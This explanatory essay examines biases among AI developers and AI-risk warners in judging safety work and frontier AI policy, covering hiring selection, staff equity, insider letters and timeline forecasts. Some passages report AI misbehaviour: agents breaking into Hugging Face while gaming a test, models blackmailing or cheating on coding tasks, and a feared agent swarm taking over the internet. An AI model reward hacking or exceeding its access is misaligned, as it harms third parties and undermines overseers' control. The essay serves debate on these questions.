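# Biases in judging the value of AI safety work and in choosing whether to speed up, withhold or regulate frontier AI

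## What is being judged, and what counts as a bias

Executives, officials, funders and researchers who make decisions about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, have to estimate how dangerous these systems will become, how soon, and how much safety research reduces the danger. Nobody can yet check these estimates, and most of the people making them have money, a career, a reputation or friendships that depend on the answers. Critics of the AI companies say that these stakes bias developers towards building, and critics of those who warn about AI say that the same kinds of stakes bias the people giving warnings towards alarm. Some observers think that nearly everyone involved is overconfident.

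Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, shows what such a judgement involves. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) explains why he was leaving a grant-making organisation, where he had studied risks from AI for about seven years, to help write the document that sets out how Claude should behave. He thought there was a double-digit percentage chance that the technology Anthropic and similar companies are building would destroy humanity's future. He still expected Anthropic to do more good than harm, mainly because a leading developer can do things that outsiders cannot, such as produce credible evidence of danger from its own systems, but he was less sure of this than he would have liked. He also thought his own work there could be worth doing even if the company did more harm than good.

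The careers charity 80,000 Hours has considered the same choice for its readers. After three surveys of people it regards as experts, its *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) gave the recommendation "it's complicated" and warned that money and social ties might make it harder to think clearly about the risks. Carlsmith had the same worry about himself. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could afford both to leave Anthropic and to see its shares lose value, but he admitted that some risk of distortion would remain. A commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why he was comfortable taking shares when an honest verdict on Claude's safety might cost him a lot of money.

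### Accelerate, withhold, regulate

Three policies underlie the individual choice. Accelerating means developing and releasing AI faster, withholding means delaying or deciding against building, releasing or publishing, and regulating means imposing legal requirements on developers.

The best reason to accelerate is that about 170,000 people die every day while we wait. Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could cure disease and reverse ageing. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who faces a dangerous operation but would probably die without it.

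People who favor withholding frontier AI reply that nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely and that humanity might not survive to learn from a mistake. Carlsmith, who wants all developers to hold back together, thinks every company on course to build superintelligence is relying on luck or on rushed safety science done by AI systems that people only half trust.

Supporters of regulation start with competition between firms. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* presents an economic model in which rival firms shift resources from safety to speed. In a large enough market, they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as a human across most tasks) even though reaching it has negative expected value. Voluntary safety standards slow only the cautious firms that adopt them, as *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* argues, so the rules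 have to bind reckless firms too.

Few people support only one of these policies. Carlsmith joined a developer, supports a coordinated halt, and suspects that he would push harder for regulation than his employer does. Under many of his assumptions, Bostrom favours moving quickly until AGI is within reach, then pausing briefly before deploying it fully. Withholding can mean anything from a global moratorium to one researcher leaving a paper unpublished. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried* argues that nearly all withholding by individuals would fail an unbiased comparison of benefits and drawbacks.

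### The vocabulary of error

A *bias* is an error that leans predictably in one direction. A shop scale that adds thirty grams to every weighing is biased, while a scale that errs by thirty grams either way at random is only imprecise. Averaging ten weighings mostly cancels the random errors but leaves the thirty-gram bias in place. Similarly, polling ten experts doesn't correct a bias that all ten share.

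*Motivated reasoning* is the mostly unconscious tendency to reach conclusions one would like to be true. A man who badly wants a house sincerely reads the surveyor's warning about damp as routine caution. *Confirmation bias* is the tendency to favour evidence and arguments that fit what one already believes, whether or not one wants it to be true. A driver who thinks that cyclists ignore red lights notices each one who rides through and few of those who stop, though she would be glad to be wrong. Someone who dreads an AI catastrophe can collect evidence for it in the same way.

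*Overconfidence* means holding a belief more firmly, or giving a narrower range, than one's accuracy warrants. A builder is overconfident if he always promises a kitchen in four to five weeks and usually takes eight. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about seven in ten of the days to which she gave a 70% chance. Judging her calibration takes many forecasts with known outcomes, not one dry day, and no such record exists for the arrival of superintelligence.

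The last two terms concern groups. A *status effect* occurs when people change what they believe or say because doing so brings them respect or standing. For example, a newcomer to a book club may decide she disliked a novel after hearing the club's most admired member call it shallow. A *selection effect* is a distortion that arises when the belief being studied has already affected who is in the group. A pollster who asks about fear of flying in a departure lounge will find little of it, because the people who fear flying most tend not to fly.

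If staff at AI companies worry less about AI than safety researchers elsewhere do, there are at least three possible explanations, which can look identical from outside. The companies may attract people who were never very worried. Newcomers may also change after they arrive. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, which a researcher wrote just before joining a company's safety team, says recruits should expect their views to drift towards the middle of whatever they read and hear each day. Or the staff may know something that outsiders do not, in which case their lower level of worry is not an error.

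### What an estimate of strategic value contains

The strategic value of safety work is how much it changes the chance of a good outcome from advanced AI, after subtracting any harm it does. The most discussed harm is the *capability side effect*, the degree to which safety work also makes AI systems more powerful or brings them sooner. 80,000 Hours gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The method made models easier to control, but it arguably also sped up the whole field, which left less time for other safety work.

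In its simplest form the estimate is a subtraction:

net value = risk removed − (months by which the work brings advanced AI forward × risk that each lost month adds)

In an invented example, a project directly lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points but also brings advanced AI forward by one month. If losing that month raises the risk by 0.1 points, the project reduces the risk by 0.1 points overall, but if it raises the risk by 0.3 points, the project adds 0.1 points overall. The project makes the world safer only if losing the month adds less than 0.2 points of risk.

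Nobody has measured how much a month's delay in launching superintelligence would reduce the chance of catastrophe, but it can be estimated from two other guesses. Suppose that launching today would carry a 20% chance of catastrophe, and that safety research cuts this chance by 6% of its size each year. A year's delay would then lower the chance by 1.2 percentage points, and a month's delay by 0.1. If research cuts the chance by 18% a year instead, a month's delay would lower it by 0.3 points. Both rates sound plausible, and nobody has a way to measure which is closer to the truth.

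Published guesses do not isolate the effect of one extra month either. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% if strong international cooperation allows ten years for safety work, and at 75% if almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. Spread evenly over 120 months, the gap is nearly 0.6 percentage points a month, well above the break-even point in the invented case. But the two situations also differ in political will and care, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the gap is due to time alone.

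There is even dispute about whether delay raises or lowers the total risk. Delay gives safety researchers more time, but it also leaves humanity exposed for longer to other dangers, such as war and engineered disease. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) concludes that delay tends to reduce the total risk if the risk from AI is high relative to all other risks to humanity's survival combined, and tends to increase it if the risk from AI is relatively low. 80,000 Hours adds that computing power may keep accumulating during a slowdown, making progress faster and more dangerous once it resumes. If, for such reasons, a month's delay made matters worse by 0.1 points, the invented project's side effect would count in its favour, and the project's net value would be +0.3.

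Some of the disagreement about a month's delay comes from different values rather than error. About 170,000 people die each day, or five million a month. The subtraction above leaves out these deaths because it covers only the risk of catastrophe, but Bostrom includes them. He asks what serves people who are already alive, and assumes that they have on average 40 more years without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, the lifespan that would follow if everybody kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, the condition becomes (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and x must be below one in three. When he lets safety research lower the risk over time, a delay is often worthwhile, but usually one of less than ten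 years. Someone who gives equal weight to all the generations that might come later will want a much lower risk before anyone launches, even if they agree with Bostrom on every fact, so neither need be biased.

The other terms of the subtraction are just as uncertain. The risk removed has to be measured against what would have happened anyway. If the next candidate for the job would have removed 0.15 points, the researcher who takes it removes only 0.05 more, though the next candidate would also have caused some of the acceleration. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* notes that company safety teams have many more applicants than places, and leaves open how much worse the next-best hire would be. 80,000 Hours thinks replacement is so hard to model that it should not count for much.

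Safety work can also do harm by changing who builds advanced AI and how much risk they accept, which the subtraction leaves out. If careful companies adopt a costly safety method and reckless ones ignore it, the reckless ones get ahead. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* points out that actors who care mainly about their own survival should accept riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole, so spreading safety techniques may not always lower the total risk. It calls any figure for the best level of risk to accept "very speculative".

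### Why bias has room here

In most trades, people find out when they have made a mistake. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained. But a researcher who takes a company job because she expects to lower the risk from AI by 0.2 percentage points will never see what would have happened if she had turned it down. The arrival of advanced AI would not settle the question either, because a good outcome is compatible with an earlier risk of 2% or 40%. Forecasts of when AI will reach a given level are easier to score than estimates of what a piece of work was worth, because they can eventually be checked.

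High stakes give people a reason to think hard, but they also give people more to lose by reaching some conclusions. A company employee who decides that the work is harmful may have to give up a salary, unvested shares and daily contact with friends. 80,000 Hours reports that some people stay in such jobs longer than they think they should because of the pay. Someone who has spent a decade warning of catastrophe also has something to lose by deciding that the danger is small.

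When nobody can observe the quantities, shading each estimate slightly can reverse the answer. If a month is really worth 0.3 points, the earlier project, which removes 0.2 points and loses one month, does harm. But a researcher who would like to go ahead, and who shades each figure by a quarter in the project's favour, puts the benefit at 0.25 points, the time lost at 0.75 months and the value of a month at 0.225 points. The project then appears to do good, by about 0.08 points. If a month is really worth 0.1 points, the project does good, but a critic who shades the figures by a quarter the other way gets 0.15 − (1.25 × 0.125), which is just below zero. A colleague could not show that either of them is wrong. Experiments on motivated reasoning can test whether people do shade their judgements like this, and whether their wishes are the cause.

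A biased person can still be right. A surgeon who earns a fee for each operation has a motive to recommend surgery, but the patient may need it anyway, and the scans are better evidence of that than the fee. Carlsmith made a similar point about his own future at Anthropic. He planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed with his new colleagues, but he would not rule out in advance learning things there that moved him closer to his colleagues' views, because he did not yet have a strong reason to distrust the conclusions he might reach.

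## The case that AI developers are biased towards building

Critics of many industries have argued that people who profit from a product are poor judges of its dangers, and Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, applied the argument to AI. Tobacco companies told the public for years that cigarettes were safe, and oil companies dismissed the link between fossil fuels and climate change. Yampolskiy expected much the same from the AI industry, because people whose careers, reputations and stock options depend on building AI would find it very hard to accept that it may be unsafe or need regulation. He thought any ethics panel would flag this conflict of interest.

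That can't be the whole story, because in 2026 many people in the industry stressed the danger and supported regulation. More than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a letter about slowing AI development, and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both said that the industry needed to pace itself. A stronger version of the charge has to explain how a company could keep taking large risks even if everyone there is honest and would rather it didn't.

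### How responsible people can make an irresponsible company

*Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* points out that, in purely financial terms, the end of the world is no worse for a company than bankruptcy. In its example, a firm has two options. Option A has a 10% chance of destroying the world and otherwise changes nothing, while option B is certain to lose the firm a fifth of its market share. If the firm's value is proportional to its market share, A reduces that value by a tenth on average and B by a fifth, so a firm that cared only about money would choose A. Its employees would presumably prefer B, but the firm could still end up with A in several ways.

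The simplest source of bias is pay. People work for a salary when they would rather stay at home, and some may go along with a gamble they dislike if the offer is large enough. But the case for bias doesn't depend on anyone accepting such an offer.

The firm might instead hire people who sincerely think that A is safe. Suppose that the true risk is 10%, and that applicants' estimates follow a bell curve with an average of 10% and a standard deviation of 5 points, so that about two-thirds of them lie between 5% and 15%. As a group, the applicants are exactly right. Now suppose that only those who put the risk below 7% join. About 27% of applicants do so, and their average estimate is

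10 − 5 × (0.333 ÷ 0.274) ≈ 3.9%

where 0.333 is the height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off and 0.274 is the share of applicants below it. (The curve gives about 2% of applicants an impossible estimate below zero. Counting those as zero raises the average to 4.1%.) The staff therefore believe that the risk is about 4%, less than half the true figure, although nobody has lied or reasoned badly. Averaging their answers would not expose the error, because they share it.

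The error grows with honest disagreement. If the standard deviation were 2 points instead of 5, the staff's average would be about 6%, much closer to the truth. Estimates of the risk from AI vary far more than the estimates in either example. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, says experts are split between those who put the chance of AI destroying civilisation at 2–20% and those who put it above 90%.

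Hiring can also select for people who worry about AI risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, claims in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many of the company's recruits chose it for its responsible practices. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates cite those practices to fit in. Even if every candidate means it, hiring may be selecting for the belief that the company reduces the risk, rather than for worry about it. Suppose that a company has no effect on the risk, that applicants' guesses about its effect average zero with the same 5-point spread, and that only those who think it lowers the risk by at least 3 points join. By the same arithmetic, the staff will believe, on average, that it lowers the risk by about 6 points. They could make this mistake even if they are right about the danger.

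A firm can choose option A even when every employee opposes it. If it dismisses or sidelines anyone who objects, each employee can see that a more compliant person would replace her and that the firm would go ahead anyway. If she objects alone, she loses her job and seems to achieve nothing, although she delays the firm somewhat and probably leaves it with a less skilled replacement. To stop the firm, she would need to act with her colleagues, and probably with the people who might replace them. Speaking to outsiders can be risky too. In 2024, a group of current and former OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from doing so, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

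The last main mechanism is divided information. If recognising the risk requires three facts, and each is known to a different team that rarely talks to the others, nobody knows enough to object. Such an arrangement can arise without anyone planning it, because firms that happen to hire, promote and organise in profitable ways tend to outlast the others. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* presents these mechanisms only to show how a company could behave recklessly without reckless staff. It leaves open how strong each mechanism is in practice, and even whether the overall effect inside AI companies favours responsible behaviour.

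### What the staff own

When Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, its employees' combined stake was worth around $232 billion at the offer price, or roughly $44 million per worker, as International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* reported. Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, estimated that about 96% of the 5,300 staff held more than $1 million and that about 600 held more than $100 million. Sacra, a research firm, counted only equity that people had already earned, assumed a lower share price, and estimated that about 2,800 current and former employees had at least $1 million. Both firms' figures come from models, since Anthropic's filing does not give individual holdings.

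This wealth gives employees a reason to stay and a reason to want the company to succeed. *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*, in The Business Times, reports that holders of Anthropic stock options had $119 billion in paper gains at the end of September. About $73 billion of that had vested, meaning that the holders had served long enough to keep it. The other $46 billion is a reason to stay, because people who resign normally lose whatever has not vested. Vested shares give their owners a reason to want the company to succeed even if they leave. If Anthropic withheld a model and its shares fell by 10% as a result, an employee with the average holding would lose about $4.4 million on paper. Employees can reduce this exposure by selling, but the company limited most of them to selling 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading and another 35% after its annual results.

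Hill's chief executive said that very few people had left Anthropic and that staff understood what they could give up by leaving, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*. This is what one would expect if money kept people there, though people also stay because they like their work or think it is important.

Employees who plan to give their shares away still have a stake in the company's success. Anthropic employees who joined before mid-May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares to charity, and the company adds three dollars for every dollar pledged, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*. A higher share price lets these donors do more good, so they have an unselfish reason to hope that the company is right to keep building.

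### Testimony from OpenAI

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, considered selective hiring very real, based on what he had seen. He wrote that many people who worry about extinction refuse to join OpenAI, and that those who join and care a lot often leave, largely because of the stress. He thought the vast majority of his colleagues do not see extinction from AGI as a serious possibility, and perhaps most do not really take AGI itself seriously. He compared them to Amazon employees, few of whom have strong opinions about the future of delivery drones. This is closer to indifference than to motivated reasoning, but it has a similar effect on what the company does.

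He gave less weight to the other mechanisms. He said that teams in any large company fail to talk to each other unless somebody works hard to make them, and he doubted that dividing information between teams explained why so few people worried. He knew of only one person whom OpenAI might have fired for acting on concerns about extinction, a case he called complicated. He said that most of the worried people who left did so because they felt sidelined or unhappy. Another commenter objected that a company known for sidelining such people filters them out almost as well as one that fires them.

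Gao also doubted that money drives the most senior people. He guessed that highly capable staff who care mainly about money leave after a few years, and that others stay because they enjoy the work or want to help shape the future. Those motives also favour building, and selling shares does not reduce them.

According to Gao, the way OpenAI allocates resources shaped research most. Promotions and larger budgets go to people whose work obviously helps the company. Projects in alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what their developers intend, therefore do much better if their supporters can argue that they will improve the product or prevent an embarrassing failure in a model already on sale. He thought this was probably why so much work described as alignment concerns current models rather than AGI.

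In a later exchange he called the thinking of safety researchers inside AI companies extremely distorted, and listed the pressures on them. They have an incentive to do work that makes systems more powerful, but little to ask how methods that work today might fail on far more capable systems. They come to see their company's success as good in itself, which he thought was especially common at Anthropic. They trust what they can observe much more than abstract arguments, though he thought some of the industry's critics should do this a little more. They can easily justify small improvements to a large product, so they attempt fewer ambitious projects. They also overrate what people inside the companies know and underrate work done elsewhere.

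One of Gao's claims could be checked. He wrote that typical employees of AI companies often underpredict both the progress of AI capabilities and the occurrence of frightening alignment failures, and that this was no coincidence. If employees mainly wanted to believe that their product was great, they should overpredict progress. Underpredicting both progress and failures would make it easier to carry on as before. But Gao gave no figures, and others in the discussion asked him for concrete examples. They also pointed out that many people outside the companies had underpredicted progress too, so that error may have nothing to do with working at an AI company.

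### Warnings from inside

In the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the letter.

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by thezvi, reproduces a count in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff had signed the open letter. The figures are rough, since they date from the day of publication and use headcounts from LinkedIn. Anthropic's higher share fits the idea that it attracts more worried people, although its chief executive's signature may have encouraged others there to sign.

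Signing committed people to little. The signatories asked for preparations, not an immediate slowdown, and could sign without accepting any particular view of the danger. The comments collected in akrolsmir's copy of the signatory list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), show that their views differed widely. One Anthropic employee did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, while an OpenAI researcher feared every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Soares called the statement "decent by the standards of 2024" but accused its drafters of playing down the danger. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 people on that copy of the list, almost a quarter, withheld their names. Some may value their privacy, but others probably thought that signing openly could hurt them.

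The letter suggests that people at AI companies can see the risk. But the signatories also wrote that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to slow the whole field. A company that wants to slow down therefore faces the same problem as an employee who dissents alone.

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who used to work at OpenAI, signed the letter and resigned about six weeks later. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but believed they had to get there first. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance of this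 happening within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". At Anthropic, this is weaker evidence against the idea that wealth reduces worry than it would be at most companies, where senior people usually own more. The value of a stake in Anthropic depends more on when someone joined than on rank, so comparing early and late recruits at the same level would be a better test.

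Later that month, Amodei himself argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. His first reason was that AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to do well on a test. He feared that a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6–12 months.

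He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators lasting access to its work, similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and on its own.

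### Candour or marketing

People who warn about their own product may be speaking honestly against their interests, or they may be advertising. Warning that a product might endanger humanity makes it sound powerful and its maker sound trustworthy. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* observed that when companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development, critics hear "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing".

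If the warnings about AI are marketing, we would expect them to come from approved speakers at commercially useful moments, and to propose remedies that burden the speaker little or burden rivals more. The companies would say little about failures that would frighten customers or legislators. If the warnings are candid, we would expect some to come from people who have nothing to sell or who lose by speaking. We would also expect the warnings to include damaging admissions and to continue when the public turns hostile.

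Amodei's essay fits both accounts, so it gives little help in choosing between them. It appeared about two months before Anthropic sold shares to the public, and Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, lists a marketing ploy for the sale as one reading of it. The only step Anthropic took alone was to admit evaluators. Slowing down would wait for an agreement, which Amodei wrote would let companies do vital safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In November he called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he also said that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. But someone who sincerely feared the technology and expected reckless rivals to overtake any company that slowed down alone would propose much the same plan.

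The statements by Coxon and Hubinger are harder to explain as marketing. A company preparing to sell shares gains little when its head of alignment science announces that it has no plan for aligning superintelligence. Politicians of both parties reacted within days. One senator described the companies as racing to build a "death machine", and Axios reported that the companies were in full panic about losing control of the politics. Calling the statements marketing that backfired would make the marketing explanation untestable, because it would then fit warnings that harm the companies as well as warnings that help them.

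The companies' actions have been more mixed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face break-in forced the company to pause its own model training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). A pause is expensive and delays new models, which suggests the concern was real. But by the end of August, OpenAI had started training a model it described as significantly more powerful than any it had released.

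So the warnings are good evidence against Yampolskiy's version of the charge, in which people whose income depends on AI fail to see its dangers. They are much weaker evidence against the stronger version, which doesn't assume that anyone fails to see the dangers. If developers are biased, their error may be in concluding from "this could kill everyone" that "we should build it anyway", which often relies on believing that their own company is the responsible one.

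### What insiders can see

Developers can reply that their views differ from outsiders' because they know more. As Axios pointed out, the largest companies work with new models weeks before the public sees them, and have early training data on future models months in advance, so their warnings may concern progress that nobody else can observe. Developers can defend their confidence in their safety methods in the same way, since an outsider who calls a method inadequate may not know how well it works on the newest model.

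In the discussion of Gao's claims about distorted thinking, someone replied with a passage by Daniel Ellsberg, the American defence analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. According to Ellsberg, officials who gain access to highly secret information soon forget what it was like to be without it, and start to regard everyone who lacks it as a fool. After two or three years they discover that the secret material leaves out a great deal, is often wrong and can mislead them as badly as a newspaper can. By then they find it very hard to learn from people without clearances, because they keep wondering whether an adviser would say the same if he knew what they know. Eventually they stop listening and think only about what they want the adviser to believe.

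Ellsberg also recalled urging Henry Kissinger, then a senior official under Nixon, to read the Pentagon Papers. Kissinger asked whether there was really anything to learn from them, since he and his colleagues now made policy very differently. Ellsberg replied that the recent disaster in Cambodia did not look so different to him.

Gao said the description of secrecy matched his experience, and added that most employees of AI companies have been there for less than two or three years. This is true of Anthropic, which had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 in September 2026, so at least 82% of its staff had been there for under two years. On Ellsberg's timetable, most of them have been there long enough to be impressed by what they know but not long enough to learn its limits.

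One weakness of the comparison is that government secrets can stay hidden for decades, whereas a new AI model usually reaches the public within months. Employees then find out whether outsiders see the model as they did. This should teach them the limits of their private knowledge faster than Ellsberg's officials learned theirs, at least for released models.

An employee who has used the next model knows better than any outsider what it can do, but this private access gives her no advantage in judging whether a rival would have built it anyway, or whether a year's delay would make the world safer. People with access also don't all reach the same conclusion. Coxon had worked inside both companies and thought that neither was behaving responsibly.

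Outside evaluators with an employee's access to an AI company could help show whether its staff's views come from knowledge or bias. If evaluators who own no shares and did not choose to work for the company came to agree with the staff after seeing the same models, knowledge would be the likelier explanation. If they remained unconvinced, hiring, pay or loyalty would look more important. By November Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators, but the test will be informative only if they can publish conclusions that the company dislikes.

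## The case that those who warn about AI are biased towards alarm

Outside evaluators own no shares in the companies they inspect, but many work for organisations that would attract less money and attention if AI turned out to be safe. Critics think such interests lead people who warn about AI to expect disaster too readily and too soon.

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, made an early version of this charge in her July 2019 essay *The AI Timelines Scam*. A timeline is an estimate of when a given level of AI will arrive, and Taylor thought money and secrecy were making timelines too short.

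### Near dates, money and secrecy

A research leader who says that AGI is ten years away can justify a bigger budget than one who says it is fifty years away. Funding therefore tends to go to people who predict early dates, whether or not they believe their predictions. One of Taylor's examples was the Human Brain Project, whose founder said in 2009 that scientists could simulate a human brain within ten years. The project won one of the European Union's largest research grants, but by 2019 it had not simulated a human brain.

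Secrecy makes predictions that AGI will arrive soon hard to challenge. Taylor described an organisation that expected AGI within about 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret, arguing that publishing them would help others build AGI sooner. Her colleague called this a very good lie, because nobody could disprove it. She also thought AI researchers discouraged public criticism and cited hostile replies to Gary Marcus, a psychologist who doubts that the field's main method can produce general intelligence. This part of her case was weaker, because one of the researchers she quoted said that she had taken him out of context and that he was even more sceptical of near-term AGI than Marcus.

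Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied in the comments. He disliked the word "scam" for what might be honest reports of unconsciously biased reasoning, but he mainly objected that Taylor had listed only the pressures in one direction. Someone could list many reasons why Americans are biased towards the Democratic Party, he wrote, but this would show little unless they also looked for biases towards the Republicans and estimated which were stronger. He suspected that an equally compelling essay could "prove" a bias towards distant dates.

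Alexander's point can be put as a Bayes factor, the number by which evidence multiplies the odds of one hypothesis against another. Suppose a skilled writer could produce a convincing essay about bias towards near dates 90% of the time if the field had that bias, and 80% of the time if it didn't. Reading the essay should then multiply the odds of bias by 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.1. A reader who thought the bias 50% likely should move to 53%.

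In 2019 there were clear pressures on researchers to predict that advanced AI was far off. Those who remembered the "AI winters", when funding collapsed after inflated promises, worried that hype would damage the field's credibility again, and many regarded long timelines as the respectable view. Taylor accepted that people feel some pull towards mainstream opinion, but she didn't think she could have written an equally strong essay on the other side without lying. She pointed out that courts hear a case for each side, and some cases turn out to be stronger than others.

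That answer is fair in principle, but her comparison of the two cases depended on what she already thought about AI. She said she would have written a very different essay, or none, if she had found the technical arguments for near-term AGI convincing. A reader who did find them convincing had little reason to accept her view of which pressures were stronger. Alexander suggested surveying AI researchers about what they would feel uncomfortable saying, which would at least provide evidence from outside the dispute. To partly remedy secrecy, another participant proposed that forecasters publish their full range of dates and say how much of it rested on reasons they would not share.

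### What has happened to timelines since

In the year Taylor wrote, machine learning researchers gave a median date of 2060 for an even chance that machines could do almost everything people can, according to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). In a series of surveys, the research group AI Impacts asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the date for an even chance was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system moved from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025, and was October 2032 on the site's question list in July 2026.

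AI forecasts have moved to earlier dates since 2019, mostly after 2022, when language models improved quickly in public view. If funding and secrecy had merely inflated the 2019 forecasts, we might have expected the dates to move later instead. One participant who had agreed with much of Taylor's essay wrote six years later that she had greatly underestimated AI's practical importance, and that the boosters had been right about the direction, whatever their incentives.

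In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor (writing as jessicata) found that most of the predictions she checked about 2025 had expected too much progress. She had made the opposite mistake in one of her own forecasts from 2023, which she marked as false because she had underestimated language models. She noted that people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to make predictions about the near future, so her collection may not represent forecasters in general.

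The shift in timelines does not refute Taylor either, because it is a change in forecasts, not the arrival of AGI. Investment in AI grew enormously in these years, so the financial pressure she described has probably become stronger. Survey answers also depend heavily on wording. Researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey gave 2098 as the date when machines could automate every occupation, 56 years later than the date they gave for every task. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential.

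### Warnings that are hard to test

The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that builds training environments for AI and hopes to automate all work, have published a criticism that doesn't rely on anyone's motives. Their essay, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Soares and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. The book claims that AIs trained by anything like current methods will acquire preferences very different from ours and, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. It compares this to evolution, which selected people for survival and reproduction, though nobody could easily have predicted that they would come to love ice cream.

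Barnett and colleagues reply that a theory about current training methods should make predictions about current models. If it predicts only what superintelligence will do, nobody can test it in time. Yudkowsky and Soares list troubling behaviour by existing models, such as blackmail in a test, cheating on coding tasks, and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". But Barnett and colleagues think these failings look human rather than alien. Hitler, for example, was a real person. Yudkowsky and Soares also give little weight to good behaviour, on the grounds that companies train chatbots to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone. That is possible, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

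They also reject the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can shape behaviour only through the genome, which holds far less information than a brain, whereas training adjusts every parameter of a neural network directly. Developers should therefore get something much closer to what they train for. They expect AI to pass through many stages in which it can resist control in some situations but cannot take over the world, which would give developers time to find and correct mistakes.

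If the criticism about testing is right, it is also a reason to suspect bias, because people whose theory can explain both good and bad behaviour will rarely see anything that makes them doubt it. Barnett and colleagues say the method is closer to theology than to science.

One defence against the charge that warnings about AI are unfalsifiable is that a theory can be tested only against a rival. Suppose a dog is in a burning room, and one observer predicts that the fire will spread and kill it, while another predicts that the fire will spread but the dog will be fine. Nothing that happens before the end can show which of them is right, so it would be odd to call only the first prediction unfalsifiable. Both predictions can still be tested against the view that the fire will go out. Similarly, people who warned about AI made claims that could be tested against those of people who thought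 AGI would not arrive in their lifetimes.

This defence works only where the rival theory predicts the same things in the meantime. Barnett and colleagues expect developers to keep finding and fixing failures as models improve, so it would count against their view if serious failures became more common or harder to fix. The Hugging Face break-in shows how hard it is to agree on which theory a failure supports. OpenAI's agents broke in while trying to do well on a test, and Barnett and colleagues had already named reward hacking, in which an AI games the measure used to score it, as a plausible risk. Yudkowsky and Soares could equally cite the break-in as a case of AI pursuing a goal that nobody intended. The two sides would need to say in advance which failures they expect and how fixable those failures will be.

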